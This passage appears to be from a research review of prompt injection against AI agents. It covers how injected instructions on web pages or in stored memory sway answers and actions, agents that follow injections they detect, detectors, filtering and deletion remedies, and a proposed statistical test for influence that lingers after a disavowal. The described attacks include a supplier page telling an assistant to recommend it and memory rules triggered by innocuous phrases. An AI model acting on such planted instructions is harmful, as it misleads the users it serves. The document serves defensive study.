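| Claude Opus 5, AgentDojo | 0.7% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, language tasks | 0.1% | 15.9% | 6.3% |
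| Claude Opus 5, language tasks | 0.8% | 7.6% | 1.5% |

On AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 look equally safe by the fixed-target score, but GPT-5.6 Sol acted on wrong near targets four times as often as Opus 5. With three attempts per sample, the wrong-target rates rose to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.5% for Opus 5.

The AgentDojo comparison has two weaknesses. Opus 5's 3.4% is consistent with 5 successes in 146 samples, against 1 in about 140 for the fixed target, so the difference could be due to chance. The success checks also differ, because for most near targets the model only has to make the specified tool call with the right key details, while for a fixed target it has to change the simulated environment. Neither problem explains the results on the language tasks, where the same judge model scored both kinds of attack and each rate comes from 4,197 attempts.

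The gap also remained in Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. Within three attempts, attacks with fixed targets succeeded on 3.2% of language samples, while attacks with wrong near targets succeeded on 36.7%.

In all of these successes, the model followed the injected instruction. Gong and colleagues didn't separate out runs in which the model had first rejected the injection, so the results aren't evidence of influence after a disavowal. They do show that a low score for one target is a poor predictor of the scores for others. An assistant that never emails the buyer's files to a stranger might still give the wrong delivery time for X because of an instruction on X's page.

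### Changed answers and changed accounts

Attacks that change only what an agent tells the user can succeed far more often than attacks that make it take an action. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BrowseSafe++* with browser agents, which read and act on web pages for a user. Their benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether an injection is present, and 32,187 of the injections come from real websites.

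Seven agents attempted 1,024 tasks. With the original injections, Claude Sonnet 5 met the attacker's goal on 2.05% of tasks. An automated attacker then revised each injection, with up to 64 attempts per task, and a task counted as lost if any version worked.

| Agent | Goal changes only the answer | Goal changes application state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.57% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.43% | 28.52% |
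| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.00% | 59.45% |
| Kimi K2 | 97.00% | 91.41% |

Changing application state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a message. A benchmark that checked only for such changes would have put Sonnet 5's failure rate at about 8%. The two columns cover different goals, and the answer-only goals may have been easier to achieve. Even so, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 seem to resist injection much better in their actions than in their answers, which does little to protect a buyer who asked only for advice.

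Chen and colleagues also tested whether models follow injections they can detect. Fifteen models judged whether a page contained an injection and, separately, carried out the user's task on the same page. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the detection test. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5.

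Those two models differ almost entirely in how often they followed the injected instructions. Their published scores imply that each flagged about 97% or 98% of the attacked pages, but also about a fifth of the clean ones. The detection test was a separate conversation, so Sonnet 5 had not rejected the injection before following it. Asking a model about a prefill after it has answered has the same problem, because it also measures detection and behaviour at different times.

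Sonnet 5's 19.74% is also hard to reconcile with its 2.05% on unrevised injections. For the 19.74%, another model judged whether the response or tool calls followed the injection, while for the 2.05%, a fixed test checked whether the agent met the attacker's goal. The pages and setup differed too, so the scoring may not explain the whole gap, but readers would judge Sonnet 5's safety very differently depending on which figure they saw.

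### Rejecting an instruction and passing it by

When an attack fails, the agent may have recognised the instruction as illegitimate or may just have carried on with something else. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, calls the first *principled rejection* and the second *incidental bypass*. For example, an agent listing today's meetings might ignore an instruction to forward data only because the instruction is unrelated to its task.

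An agent that rejects an instruction because a web page has no authority over it should also reject a subtler one from the same page, but an agent that bypassed the instruction because it was irrelevant might follow one that fits the task. Near-target attacks fit the task by design, so bypass offers little protection against them. This may partly explain Gong and colleagues' results, though they didn't test it.

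An attack can also fail because the agent never reads the injection. Rashidi separates this out with a simple formula:

attack success rate = chance of reading the injection × chance of following it once read

Rashidi gave GPT-4o-mini 20 small office tasks. The agent followed the injection in 12 runs (60%) when it was in the first tool's output, but in only 4 (20%) when it was in the second tool's output. The rate fell largely because the agent often finished without using a second tool, so it read the injection in only 7 runs, compared with 18 when it was in the first tool's output. Among the runs in which the agent read the injection, the share in which it followed it fell only from 67% to 57%.

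Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% on the same tasks. When the injection was in the first tool's output, Haiku called no tool in 9 of the 20 runs, so the injection never reached it. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not follow the injection. Rashidi predicts that Haiku's rate would move towards 60% if it had to use tools every time, but those 11 runs are evidence against this.

Rashidi counted all 11 as resistance, based only on the number of tools called, and says that this measure can't separate rejection from bypass. In the example given of principled rejection, Haiku read an instruction to change someone's permissions and replied, "The audit is complete. No immediate action is required," without mentioning the instruction. Rashidi's definition of principled rejection requires the agent to recognise the instruction explicitly, so this example could just as well be bypass.

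Agents can also abandon the user's task because they believe the injection. *INFUSE* describes agents that do this after accepting a fake business rule. If the attacker wanted some other action, the attack would count as a failure in the attack success rate, just as it would if the agent had spotted the injection and finished the task.

### Traces inside the model

Since outputs leave so much unclear, some researchers have looked for injections in a model's activations instead. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced a detector for *task drift*, their term for a departure from the user's instructions caused by outside data. They recorded the model's activations at the last token twice, once after it had read only the user's request and once after it had also read a document, and subtracted:

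activation delta = activations after request and document − activations after request alone

In both cases, the recorded text ended by asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the deltas to separate documents with an injected task from clean ones. On unfamiliar attacks, the classifier scored at least 0.99 for all six models tested. This score is the chance that it ranks a random injected example above a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

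Drift in this sense is about as large whether or not the model carries out the injected task. Abdelnabi and colleagues found this by running the same examples normally and having GPT-4 check whether the model had executed the task. They see this as an advantage, because a detector can then catch an injection without predicting whether it will succeed. But it makes drift a poor measure of residual influence, because its size does little to predict what the model will do. They also read the activations before the model had written anything, so their measurements can't show what remains after the model disavows an injection.

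The drift signal fell significantly when the prompt included a warning that the text contained instructions the model should ignore, so the trace doesn't depend only on whether an injection is present. A warning in advance may change how the model processes the text, as specific warnings seem to do for people. This doesn't show that a rejection written afterwards would have the same effect.

Later detectors have shown more clearly that a model can register an injection internally and still follow it. Dong and colleagues trained theirs to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the model did next. Across eight open models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, the scores ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks and tasks not seen in training. For Qwen3-8B, the score was 0.999 even on attacks that the researchers had revised until they worked, so the model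 had a strong internal signal of the injection while following its instructions.

Dong and colleagues then built a defence that, when the detector fired, inserted a short passage of reasoning against the injection at the start of the model's thinking. This is close to writing a disavowal on the model's behalf. In difficult AgentDojo settings, it cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. A disavowal at the right moment can evidently prevent much outright obedience, but the attack success rate doesn't show whether it also removes smaller effects.

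Some internal signals may track influence better than others. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five detection methods on 2,000 attacks per model and scored successful and failed attacks separately, each against the same 1,000 clean prompts. The contrast appears between PIShield, which uses a classifier trained to recognise injected prompts, and Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction.

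| Method | Qwen3.6-35B: successful attacks | Failed attacks | Gemma-4-26B: successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield was better at detecting failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy to recognise and reject, while a subtler one leaves a weaker sign of recognition and has more effect. Attention Tracker was better at detecting successful attacks, which makes sense if a model has to attend to an instruction to follow it. Differences in wording could explain some of this, because the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions, but for Qwen the stronger versions made up only 53 of the 800 successes.

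Attention Tracker's scores on failed attacks are the most relevant to residual influence. At 0.691 and 0.636, they are well above chance, so the injected text drew some attention away from the user's instruction even when the model didn't visibly comply. That shift might have slightly changed the answers, or it might have helped the model recognise and reject the injection. An attack counted as successful only if the model complied visibly and materially, so a slightly slanted summary would have counted as a failed attack.

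*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) also separates recognising an attack from complying with it. It found that Qwen3-4B's early layers already distinguished attacks from ordinary questions, but that interventions before layer 19 almost never changed whether the model complied.

### No comparison after a flag

Non-exhaustive searches of the research literature found no study that compares clean runs of a task with runs of the same task in which the agent flagged an injection and continued with the user's task.

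The nearest match is *AdvSim2Real* (2026), which trained web agents to resist injections in a web environment simulated by another model. It compares 9,449 pairs of runs with the same agent, task and random seed, one clean and one attacked. The agent did well in both runs in 48.9% of pairs, only in the clean run in 29.1%, only in the attacked run in 5.5%, and in neither in 16.6%. The pairs where it did well only in the attacked run give an idea of how much results vary by chance. The share of good runs fell from 78.0% in clean runs to 54.4% in attacked ones.

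That is a large effect with a proper control, but the comparison includes every attacked run, even those where the agent simply obeyed the injection. Some of the effect may not come from the agent. In 13.4% of the pairs that went from good to bad, the agent took the same actions both times and only its final message differed. In one example, an injected warning influenced the website simulator, which announced that the site had blocked a submission, and the agent accurately reported this to the user.

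In their email test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian scored whether the models gave a warning and whether they sent an email, but didn't compare the models' summaries with summaries of the same emails without the injection. A model that gave a warning and sent nothing would have got a perfect score even if its summary repeated one of the attacker's claims as fact, which the comparison could have revealed.

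## Deleting injected content from context and memory

If a written rejection can't be relied on to cancel the influence of injected content, the software running the model can remove the content itself. It can filter the content out before the model reads it, restart the model from a point before the exposure, or cut the content out later and keep what the model has written since. In the supplier case, these remedies would leave different things behind:

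| Remedy | What may still favour X | What the assistant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter X's page first | Anything the filter missed | Facts that the filter removed along with the line |
| Restart from before the assistant opened the page | Notes saved outside the conversation, and the line itself if the assistant opens the page again | All work since the restart point |
| Cut out the line and keep the later text | Notes, plans and comparisons written after reading the line | The text that its own later remarks refer to |

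### Filtering and isolation

Injected content can have no lingering influence if a filter removes it before the model reads it. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, filters tool output with fixed rules instead of another model. It removes fake user and system messages, replaces instructions to the agent with a placeholder, and removes claims that a payee's bank account has changed.

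The line on X's page would probably trigger the rule about text addressed to the agent. But when SPILLWAY finds such text, it removes everything from there to the end of the tool's output. X's line sits between the price list and the delivery terms, so the assistant would keep the prices and lose the delivery terms. A false claim that auditors had measured X's on-time delivery at 99% would probably get through, because it isn't addressed to the agent.

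A more selective filter can keep more of the legitimate content. In an example from *AgentSentry* (2026), an agent comparing hotels receives a tool result that contains injected instructions. The defence neutralises the instructions but keeps the ratings and the lowest nightly prices. The agent's next step is to look up reviews of London hotels, whether it is given the original result or the cleaned one. This resembles a comparison with a clean control, but it covers only one action, so it can't show whether the agent would later describe a hotel too favourably.

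Removing every instruction would also remove some that the agent needs. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a tool result that tells the agent to confirm something by entering a code from the user's inbox. An agent that ignored that instruction couldn't finish the task.

Developers can also ensure that the model planning the work never reads untrusted text. A second model reads X's page and gives the planner only certain fields, such as the price and delivery time. The second model still reads X's instruction, though, and might report a delivery time of three days instead of five. The planner also misses any information that has no field, such as a notice that X will stop making the product in March.

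Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tested a simpler form of isolation on GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, the model adopted injected content in 75% of runs. Running each tool call in a fresh context reduced this to 50%, and scrubbing suspicious text from the model's replies reduced it to 25%. Each figure comes from 25 runs of the same four scenarios, so the round numbers probably mean that isolation fixed one whole scenario and scrubbing fixed two. This is weak evidence of how well either defence would work against other attacks, and Wang does not report how much either reduces the model's usefulness.

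Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, measured how task completion changed under a defence that blocks suspicious actions instead of removing text. With the model GLM-5, the defence cut the rate of unsafe outcomes under indirect injection from 9.4% to 5.0%, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 96.1% to 85.1%. Whether the defence is worth using depends on how much harm an unsafe outcome does.

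### Going back to before the exposure

A restart would remove all influence if it returned everything to its earlier state. Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs*, built a controller that chooses between answers from three models and adds only the chosen answer to a trusted context. If incoming material makes the context drift too far, the controller restores an earlier checkpoint. No injection got past the controller in 500 turns, but it restored a checkpoint in only two of them (0.4%), so the result provides very little evidence about how well such restarts work.

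Wang measured the effect of a reset more directly. Returning the agent to its initial state reduced its average departure from normal behaviour by about a third, from 0.101 to 0.067. The remaining departure may be ordinary variation between runs, which even a complete reset would leave, or something outside the conversation may have survived, such as a tool's settings. With nine trials per condition, it's hard to tell which.

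Choosing the restart point can also be hard. Wang injected four kinds of content into conversations with three models and checked for its effects over the next 20 turns. In three of the twelve combinations, none of the five runs showed the injected behaviour at the turn of injection, but all five showed it at turn 20. (Wang reports four combinations, but the published counts show three.) A developer who restarts from the last point where the agent behaved normally could therefore still include the injected content. A record of when each piece of outside text arrived would be a better guide.

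After a restart, the assistant still has to compare the suppliers. If it opens X's page again, it will read the same injected line, so a restart usually needs a filter as well.

### Cutting it out afterwards

Deleting only the injected text discards less of the context, but the model's later text may depend on what was deleted. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows information persisting after deletion in commercial chatbots. A user removes a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asks it to forget the fact. Copilot says it won't retain the fact but refers to it later, because it is still in the chat history. In Gemini, deleting the user's messages didn't remove the information when the chatbot's replies still contained it.

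A limited context window doesn't solve this. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, a user says that they live in Paris, and the model's context holds only the five latest messages. The model's last reply still reveals the location after the original message has dropped out of the context, because it draws on an earlier reply that was based on that message.

Ohrimenko therefore defines deletion strictly. A message *taints* every reply the model wrote with that message in its context, every reply written with one of those replies in context, and so on. Deleting the message means deleting all of these replies too. In an ordinary chat, the model writes each reply with the whole conversation in context, so a strict deletion removes every reply after the message and discards as much of the model's work as a restart does.

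Ohrimenko's system reduces the loss by giving the model only the relevant earlier messages and recording which ones it used. If the assistant had assessed supplier Y without X's page in its context, that assessment could stay. But the definition covers only the model's messages, so a buyer's reply to a tainted ranking, such as "Good, let's go with X", would also stay.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured what remains after a deletion that doesn't follow these links. They placed a made-up secret in an agent's memory, had the software build a summary, and then deleted the original record. A single direct question recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in about two thirds of cases, and never in a matched control where the agent hadn't received it.

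The summary repeated the secret word for word, so it isn't surprising that the model could find it. Some of the failures may be scoring errors, because a correct answer in the wrong format counted as a miss. In a separate, more informative test, the complete secret was gone, but its three parts remained in separate records, along with a rule for joining them. Searching the memory for the complete secret would have found nothing to delete, yet three models rebuilt it exactly in 62% to 99% of cases.

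Recovery fell to zero when the software also deleted or rebuilt every summary that drew on the original record. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern. For information held in summaries, deleting only the original record was statistically no better than deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary from clean material, deleting it, or replacing it with a marker noting the removal each reduced recovery to zero.

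Both studies test whether a specific fact can still be recovered. Failing to recover one doesn't rule out influence, because X's line could have biased a note saying that X "looks like the strongest option" without leaving any recoverable fact.

These deletions also need a complete record of where each piece of content came from, which real systems may lack. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation, and it consults older memories when it writes new ones. The version examined, mem0 2.2.1, also copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that summaries that drop detail also destroy the record of origins that a later deletion would need.

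Software can delete more selectively when it has a record of where each memory came from. *Stashbird* (2026) records which conversations support each stored relation. When a conversation is deleted, it removes only the relations that no other conversation supports and marks the affected summaries for rewriting. A truth maintenance system handles a withdrawn premise in a similar way. If X's price also appeared in a separate email conversation, deleting the conversation about X's web page would leave the price in memory.

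### Contaminated memory

Stored memory matters to attackers because injected text in the agent's notes looks like something the agent or its user decided earlier, whereas the same text on a web page is plainly someone else's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as untrusted content gaining the status of trusted internal state without any person approving it.

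Li and colleagues' AgentCanary benchmark includes 104 tasks in which the agent's memory is contaminated from the start. A hidden rule links a harmless-sounding phrase, such as "according to my standard performance testing procedure", to a harmful action. The user then makes an ordinary request containing the phrase. Averaged over twelve models, 42% of these tasks ended in an unsafe outcome, compared with 9% of tasks with indirect injections. The table shows five of the models, and its middle column covers injections marked as important.

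| Model | Unsafe outcomes: injection in outside content | Unsafe outcomes: rule already in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.4% | 35.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 13.8% | 57.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.0% | 67.3% |

GPT-5.4 never produced an unsafe outcome with these injections, so a test limited to web pages and emails would have missed its weakness. But the two columns don't compare the same attack, because in the memory tasks the user's own request contains the trigger phrase, which makes the rule look like the user's wish. Claude Opus 4.6 judged every run, including its own, so its excellent score warrants some caution. Because the memory was contaminated from the start, the results don't measure how often an attacker could plant the rule there.

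In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would save an injected instruction and act on it in later sessions. An email or other file told the agent to save the instruction in its memory or its list of scheduled tasks, and the attacker did nothing more. The researchers then started five new sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the instruction in 8 of 36 memory attacks and acted on six to eight of those instructions in each later session. GPT-5.4 saved only three but acted on all three in every later session.

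The effect persisted because each session began with an empty chat but the same contaminated file. Opening a new chat left the injected content in place here, even though it may feel like a restart to a user.

Xu and colleagues also told agents that they could inspect and edit their stored files and challenge anything suspicious. The agents didn't voluntarily delete or amend a single entry. Labelling the files as untrusted rarely changed what agents did with instructions already in them. A general warning to be careful with stored information stopped Sonnet from saving any of the instructions, but Sonnet's usefulness score under attack fell from 87.9% to 78.6%. With the same warning, the success rate of memory attacks on Qwen3-235B rose from 52.8% to 72.2%.

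Injected content can also affect an agent's work very quickly. In Wang's test, GPT-4o-mini made an average of 1.07 tool calls before its output first showed the effect, ranging from 0.70 for security analysis to 1.50 for code recommendation. Wang tested only this model, but if others are similar, an agent will often have written something affected before anyone notices the injection.

That text can then spread to other agents. Wang set up a chain of four GPT-4o-mini agents with separate contexts and injected content only into the first. The content appeared in the first agent's output in 40 of 100 runs and in the last agent's output in 75. So in at least 35 runs, the content affected the final output even though the first agent's output had looked clean. Validating outputs at each handover reduced the last agent's count to zero, but this relied on reference outputs made before the injection,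 which a developer would rarely have.

Deleting an injected memory entry can stop an agent from retrieving that entry, but not later entries based on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) proposes measuring the two kinds of retrieval separately, which would help someone cleaning up a memory tell which is happening.

### When the error returns from outside

Even a thorough clean-up fails if the same content keeps arriving. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated small online communities in which models wrote articles from a mixture of true and false accounts. Later articles drew on earlier ones in one version of the simulation, and on additional outside material instead in the other.

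Reusing the articles raised the number containing the complete false claim from 85 to 92 out of 96, while the number endorsing it fell from 22 to 14. The models often attributed the claim to other people. This made the articles more cautious but left the whole claim in the text for the next writer, much as a disavowal repeats the instruction it rejects.

Liu then removed the false details from past articles while keeping their length, their correct information and their references to a dispute. One article had said that most community posts placed a NASA briefing in Houston, when it was in Washington. The edited version said only that they placed it "in one location". A model that read the edited version still wrote, "Most community posts place the event in Houston". The model could get the city from the outside material, which still included the false account.

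The edits made almost no difference. In the first sample, 35 of 48 new articles contained the complete error without rejecting it when the details stayed in, and 36 did when Liu removed them. In the second sample, 36 did in both conditions. These averages probably understate the effect an edit can have, because many of the past articles had no suitable detail to remove and so were left unchanged. In both samples, removing the detail stopped one model from repeating one false quotation, although each sample had only two such articles per condition.

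The experiment shows that cleaning an agent's notes may achieve little while its sources stay the same. If three review sites repeat X's claim about on-time delivery, deleting the claim from the notes won't keep it out of the next comparison. The old articles may also have had an influence that the experiment couldn't detect, since the outside material could have supplied the error without them.

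### Suppressing what newer information replaces

Software could also leave old information in the context but make the model pay less attention to it. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposes a method called SleepGate for values that newer ones have replaced, a problem that instructions to forget barely improved in Wang and Sun's tests. A small network gives each entry in the key-value cache a retention score *r* between 0 and 1. The model then processes the text again with each entry's attention weight multiplied by

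*r*^5

before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. An entry with a score of 0.01 has its weight multiplied by 0.0000000001, so it has practically no direct effect.

Xie tested the method by giving a model a series of values for one item and asking for the latest.

| Number of values | Correct with SleepGate | Outdated value given with SleepGate | Correct with an ordinary cache |
|---|---|---|---|
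| 1 | 82.5% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 62.0% | 2.5% |

SleepGate works very well up to ten values and then breaks down. With a single value there is nothing to forget, yet the model with the ordinary cache was right only 8% of the time, so it had barely learned the task. Some of SleepGate's advantage over it must therefore come from something other than forgetting, perhaps its different training. The experiments also used a model with only 793,000 parameters and only artificial data, so it isn't clear whether the method would work in a real assistant.

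SleepGate also isn't designed for most injections, because it looks for entries that a similar, later entry has replaced, and nothing replaces X's instruction to recommend X. An attacker might even exploit it by posting a false price that looks like an update, which would cause the model to suppress the true one.

### What deletion costs

If the software deletes X's line without leaving a trace, the assistant has no record that X tried to manipulate it. It can't tell the buyer, and it has no reason to be more careful with X's other claims or with the same page next month. The software could report the attempt to the buyer directly, or leave a marker saying that it removed an instruction aimed at AI systems. In the memory tests, such a marker prevented recovery as effectively as full deletion did, but the marker could still lower X's ranking.

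The marker shouldn't quote the instruction, and the software would also have to cut any promise to ignore it that repeats the wording.

Deleting X's whole page would be simpler and would remove more of the injected content, but the assistant would then have to rank X without its prices and delivery terms.

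## How to test for residual influence

The following design is a proposal. Each part comes from an existing experiment, but searches have found no published study that combines them all.

### Four versions of the same task

The experimenter runs each task in four versions, or arms. In the supplier case they would be:

| Arm | What the assistant works from | What the arm shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The three suppliers' pages, without X's line | How often it chooses X anyway |
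| Uncorrected | The same pages with the line, and no disavowal | The line's full effect |
| Disavowed | The pages with the line, then a disavowal | What remains after the disavowal |
| Excised | The same as the disavowed arm, but the software deletes the line and the disavowal before the ranking and keeps the notes | What remains after deletion |

The warehouse fire experiments already used the first three. The fourth helps locate any remaining influence. If X's advantage disappears when the software deletes the line, the assistant was probably still relying on it. If the advantage persists, it probably comes from the assistant's notes.

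Deleting text can change a model's answer regardless of what the text said. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) controls for this by comparing the effect of deleting the most influential post from a feed with that of deleting a random post. Here, the experimenter could delete an ordinary sentence from X's page in some extra clean runs. Adding text can also have effects unrelated to its content. To separate these out, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with neutral filler of the same length. The clean version of X's page could similarly have a harmless sentence in place of the injected line.

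### The residual share

The first three arms give a simple measure of how much of the effect is left:

residual share = (disavowed − clean) / (uncorrected − clean)

Suppose the assistant chooses X in 30% of clean runs, 70% of uncorrected runs and 38% of disavowed runs. (These numbers, like the others for the supplier case, are invented.) The residual share is then

(38 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 8 / 40 = 20%

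The disavowal removed four fifths of the line's effect, so the remaining share is 20%. A share of 0% would mean the disavowal removed the whole effect, and 100% would mean it removed none. A negative share would indicate overcorrection, and a share above 100% a backfire effect.

Experimenters can estimate the share of influence that remains only if the injected content had a clear effect before correction. *SearchInject* (2026) tested a filter on 104 attacks with clean, attacked and filtered runs, but found no confirmed hijacks even without the filter, so it couldn't estimate how much the filter reduced them. When the uncorrected arm hardly differs from the clean one, experimenters should report only the gap between the disavowed and clean arms.

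The share also depends on whether it is calculated from percentages or log-odds. In the supplier example, the results are close, at 20% and 21%. But if the three rates were 5%, 95% and 10%, the share would be 6% from percentages and 13% from log-odds. A report should therefore always give the three rates along with the share.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) came closest to this design. In each conversation, a user argued more and more insistently for one wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters answered 500 questions from each of two sets. Shnaidman compared the probability of the wrong answer with its probability in a clean conversation about the same question. On the harder set, after the user asked the model to ignore the claim, the wrong answer was still 63 percentage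 points more likely than in the clean conversation for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 27 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

A model counted as recovered only if five averages were all close to their clean values. For example, the probability of the wrong answer had to be within 2.5 points of its clean value. When the user retracted the claim, only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set recovered. A stronger system instruction and a request to verify the answer did no better. All 14 recovered when the software removed the pressure from the context.

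That perfect score was almost guaranteed, because removing the whole argument leaves nearly the same text as the clean prompt. An agent that had saved notes while the argument was in context would be a harder test. The corrections also came from the user or the system, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model disavows the claim on its own.

### How many runs

With 500 runs per arm, the standard error of the 8-point gap between the disavowed and clean arms is

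√(0.30 × 0.70 / 500 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 500) ≈ 0.030

or 3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 2 to 14 points. The assistant probably does still favour X, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The residual share could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%.

With 50 runs per arm, the interval extends from −10.5 to 26.5 points, which includes zero. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points at the usual 5% significance level requires about 546 runs per arm. Smaller gaps require many more runs. If deletion lowered X's rate from 38% to 34%, detecting the remaining 4-point gap would take about 2,130 runs per arm.

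These calculations treat all runs as independent. Five hundred runs with the same three web pages would show how the assistant treats those three suppliers, but not how it treats suppliers in general. Testing how it treats suppliers in general requires many different supplier comparisons. In its *New Report* on evaluating AI, the US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

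Repeated runs of the same task tend to give similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating standard errors by group in such cases. On one reading test with several questions per passage, this made the standard error three times as large.

Using the same tasks in every arm recovers some of the lost precision. For each task, the experimenter subtracts the clean rate from the disavowed rate, then averages the differences. The variance of a difference between two scores *A* and *B* is

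Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

If X is a good supplier in some comparisons, it will do well there in both arms, so the covariance is positive and the estimated difference is more precise.

If the model answers without reasoning first, the experimenter can also read the probability of each answer instead of counting choices over many runs. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Lowering it can also hide residual influence. Suppose the probability of X rises from 30% to 38% while Y's falls from 45% to 40%. At a temperature of zero, the assistant would choose Y every time in both arms, and the test would show no influence.

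### No significant difference

With 50 runs per arm, a non-significant difference between 38% and 30% does not show that the disavowal worked. The confidence interval for the difference ranges from an overcorrection of 10 points to about two thirds of the line's full effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which based this conclusion on a non-significant result.

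An *equivalence test* can provide evidence that an effect is negligible. The experimenter first chooses an *equivalence margin*, the largest gap that wouldn't matter in practice. One test then tries to rule out a gap above the margin, and another tries to rule out a gap equally far below zero. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. For a margin of 5 points, some possible results are:

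| Runs per arm | X chosen: clean | X chosen: disavowed | 90% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 38% | −7.5 to 23.5 | Undetermined |
| 500 | 30% | 38% | 3.1 to 12.9 | Some influence remains, and it may exceed the margin |
| 1,500 | 30% | 31% | −1.8 to 3.8 | Any influence is within the margin |
| 10,000 | 30% | 32% | 0.9 to 3.1 | Some influence remains, but it is within the margin |

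Only the last two rows support a claim that the disavowal worked well enough. If the true gap is zero, an experimenter needs about 1,440 runs per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 5 points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses a planning formula that would give only about 1,040. That formula doesn't account for the test failing on either side, so 1,040 runs per arm would actually give about a 60% chance. Pairing the tasks can lower either run count considerably.

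The margin should depend on what is at stake. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. For a buyer, the consequences of a shift matter more than the size of other effects. A 5-point shift over 1,000 purchasing decisions gives X about 50 extra contracts, which its competitors would probably not consider negligible.

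The tester also has to choose the margin before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a margin calculated from the data shows only which effects the data exclude. It adds that residues too small to detect in one test could accumulate when a model's output feeds into later rounds. This is a particular problem for agents that save notes, so a margin acceptable for one ranking may be too generous for a memory entry.

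Setting the smallest effect of interest in advance also guards against taking a trivial result too seriously. Jhang did this for 45 planned tests of bias in language models. Eleven confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set.

### Checking the test

Two samples of clean runs should give the same result, apart from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls comparing two such samples a *null test*. If they often differ by 8 points when such differences should be rare according to the calculation, the calculation has left out some source of variation, such as a change the provider made to the model halfway through. Running the arms in mixed order, instead of one after another, helps protect against this.

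The test should also respond to an influence of known strength. Kaplan trained models on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful, to see how small a change the test could detect. An injected line could likewise range from a mild suggestion to a direct order. Strength can also change how good the recovery looks. When McKenzie and colleagues varied the strength of steering, restarts improved the answer most often (83% of the time) when the steering was somewhat weaker than their usual setting.

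Kaplan's results also suggest testing models with reasoning both on and off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share increased. Kaplan studied training, and text in the context may behave differently, but finding out requires testing both settings.

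### Mirrored injections

The assistant's choices may differ between the disavowed and clean arms because the injected line pulled it towards X, or because a suspicious page made it more cautious or more erratic in general. To separate these explanations, the experimenter adds a mirrored injection, which uses the same wording but asks for Y and appears on Y's page. The anchoring index similarly compares high anchors with low ones.

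If the assistant chooses X in 30% of clean runs, the two disavowed injections might produce these patterns:

| What remains after the disavowal | X chosen after the line for X | X chosen after the line for Y |
|---|---|---|
| A pull towards the named supplier | 38% | 26% |
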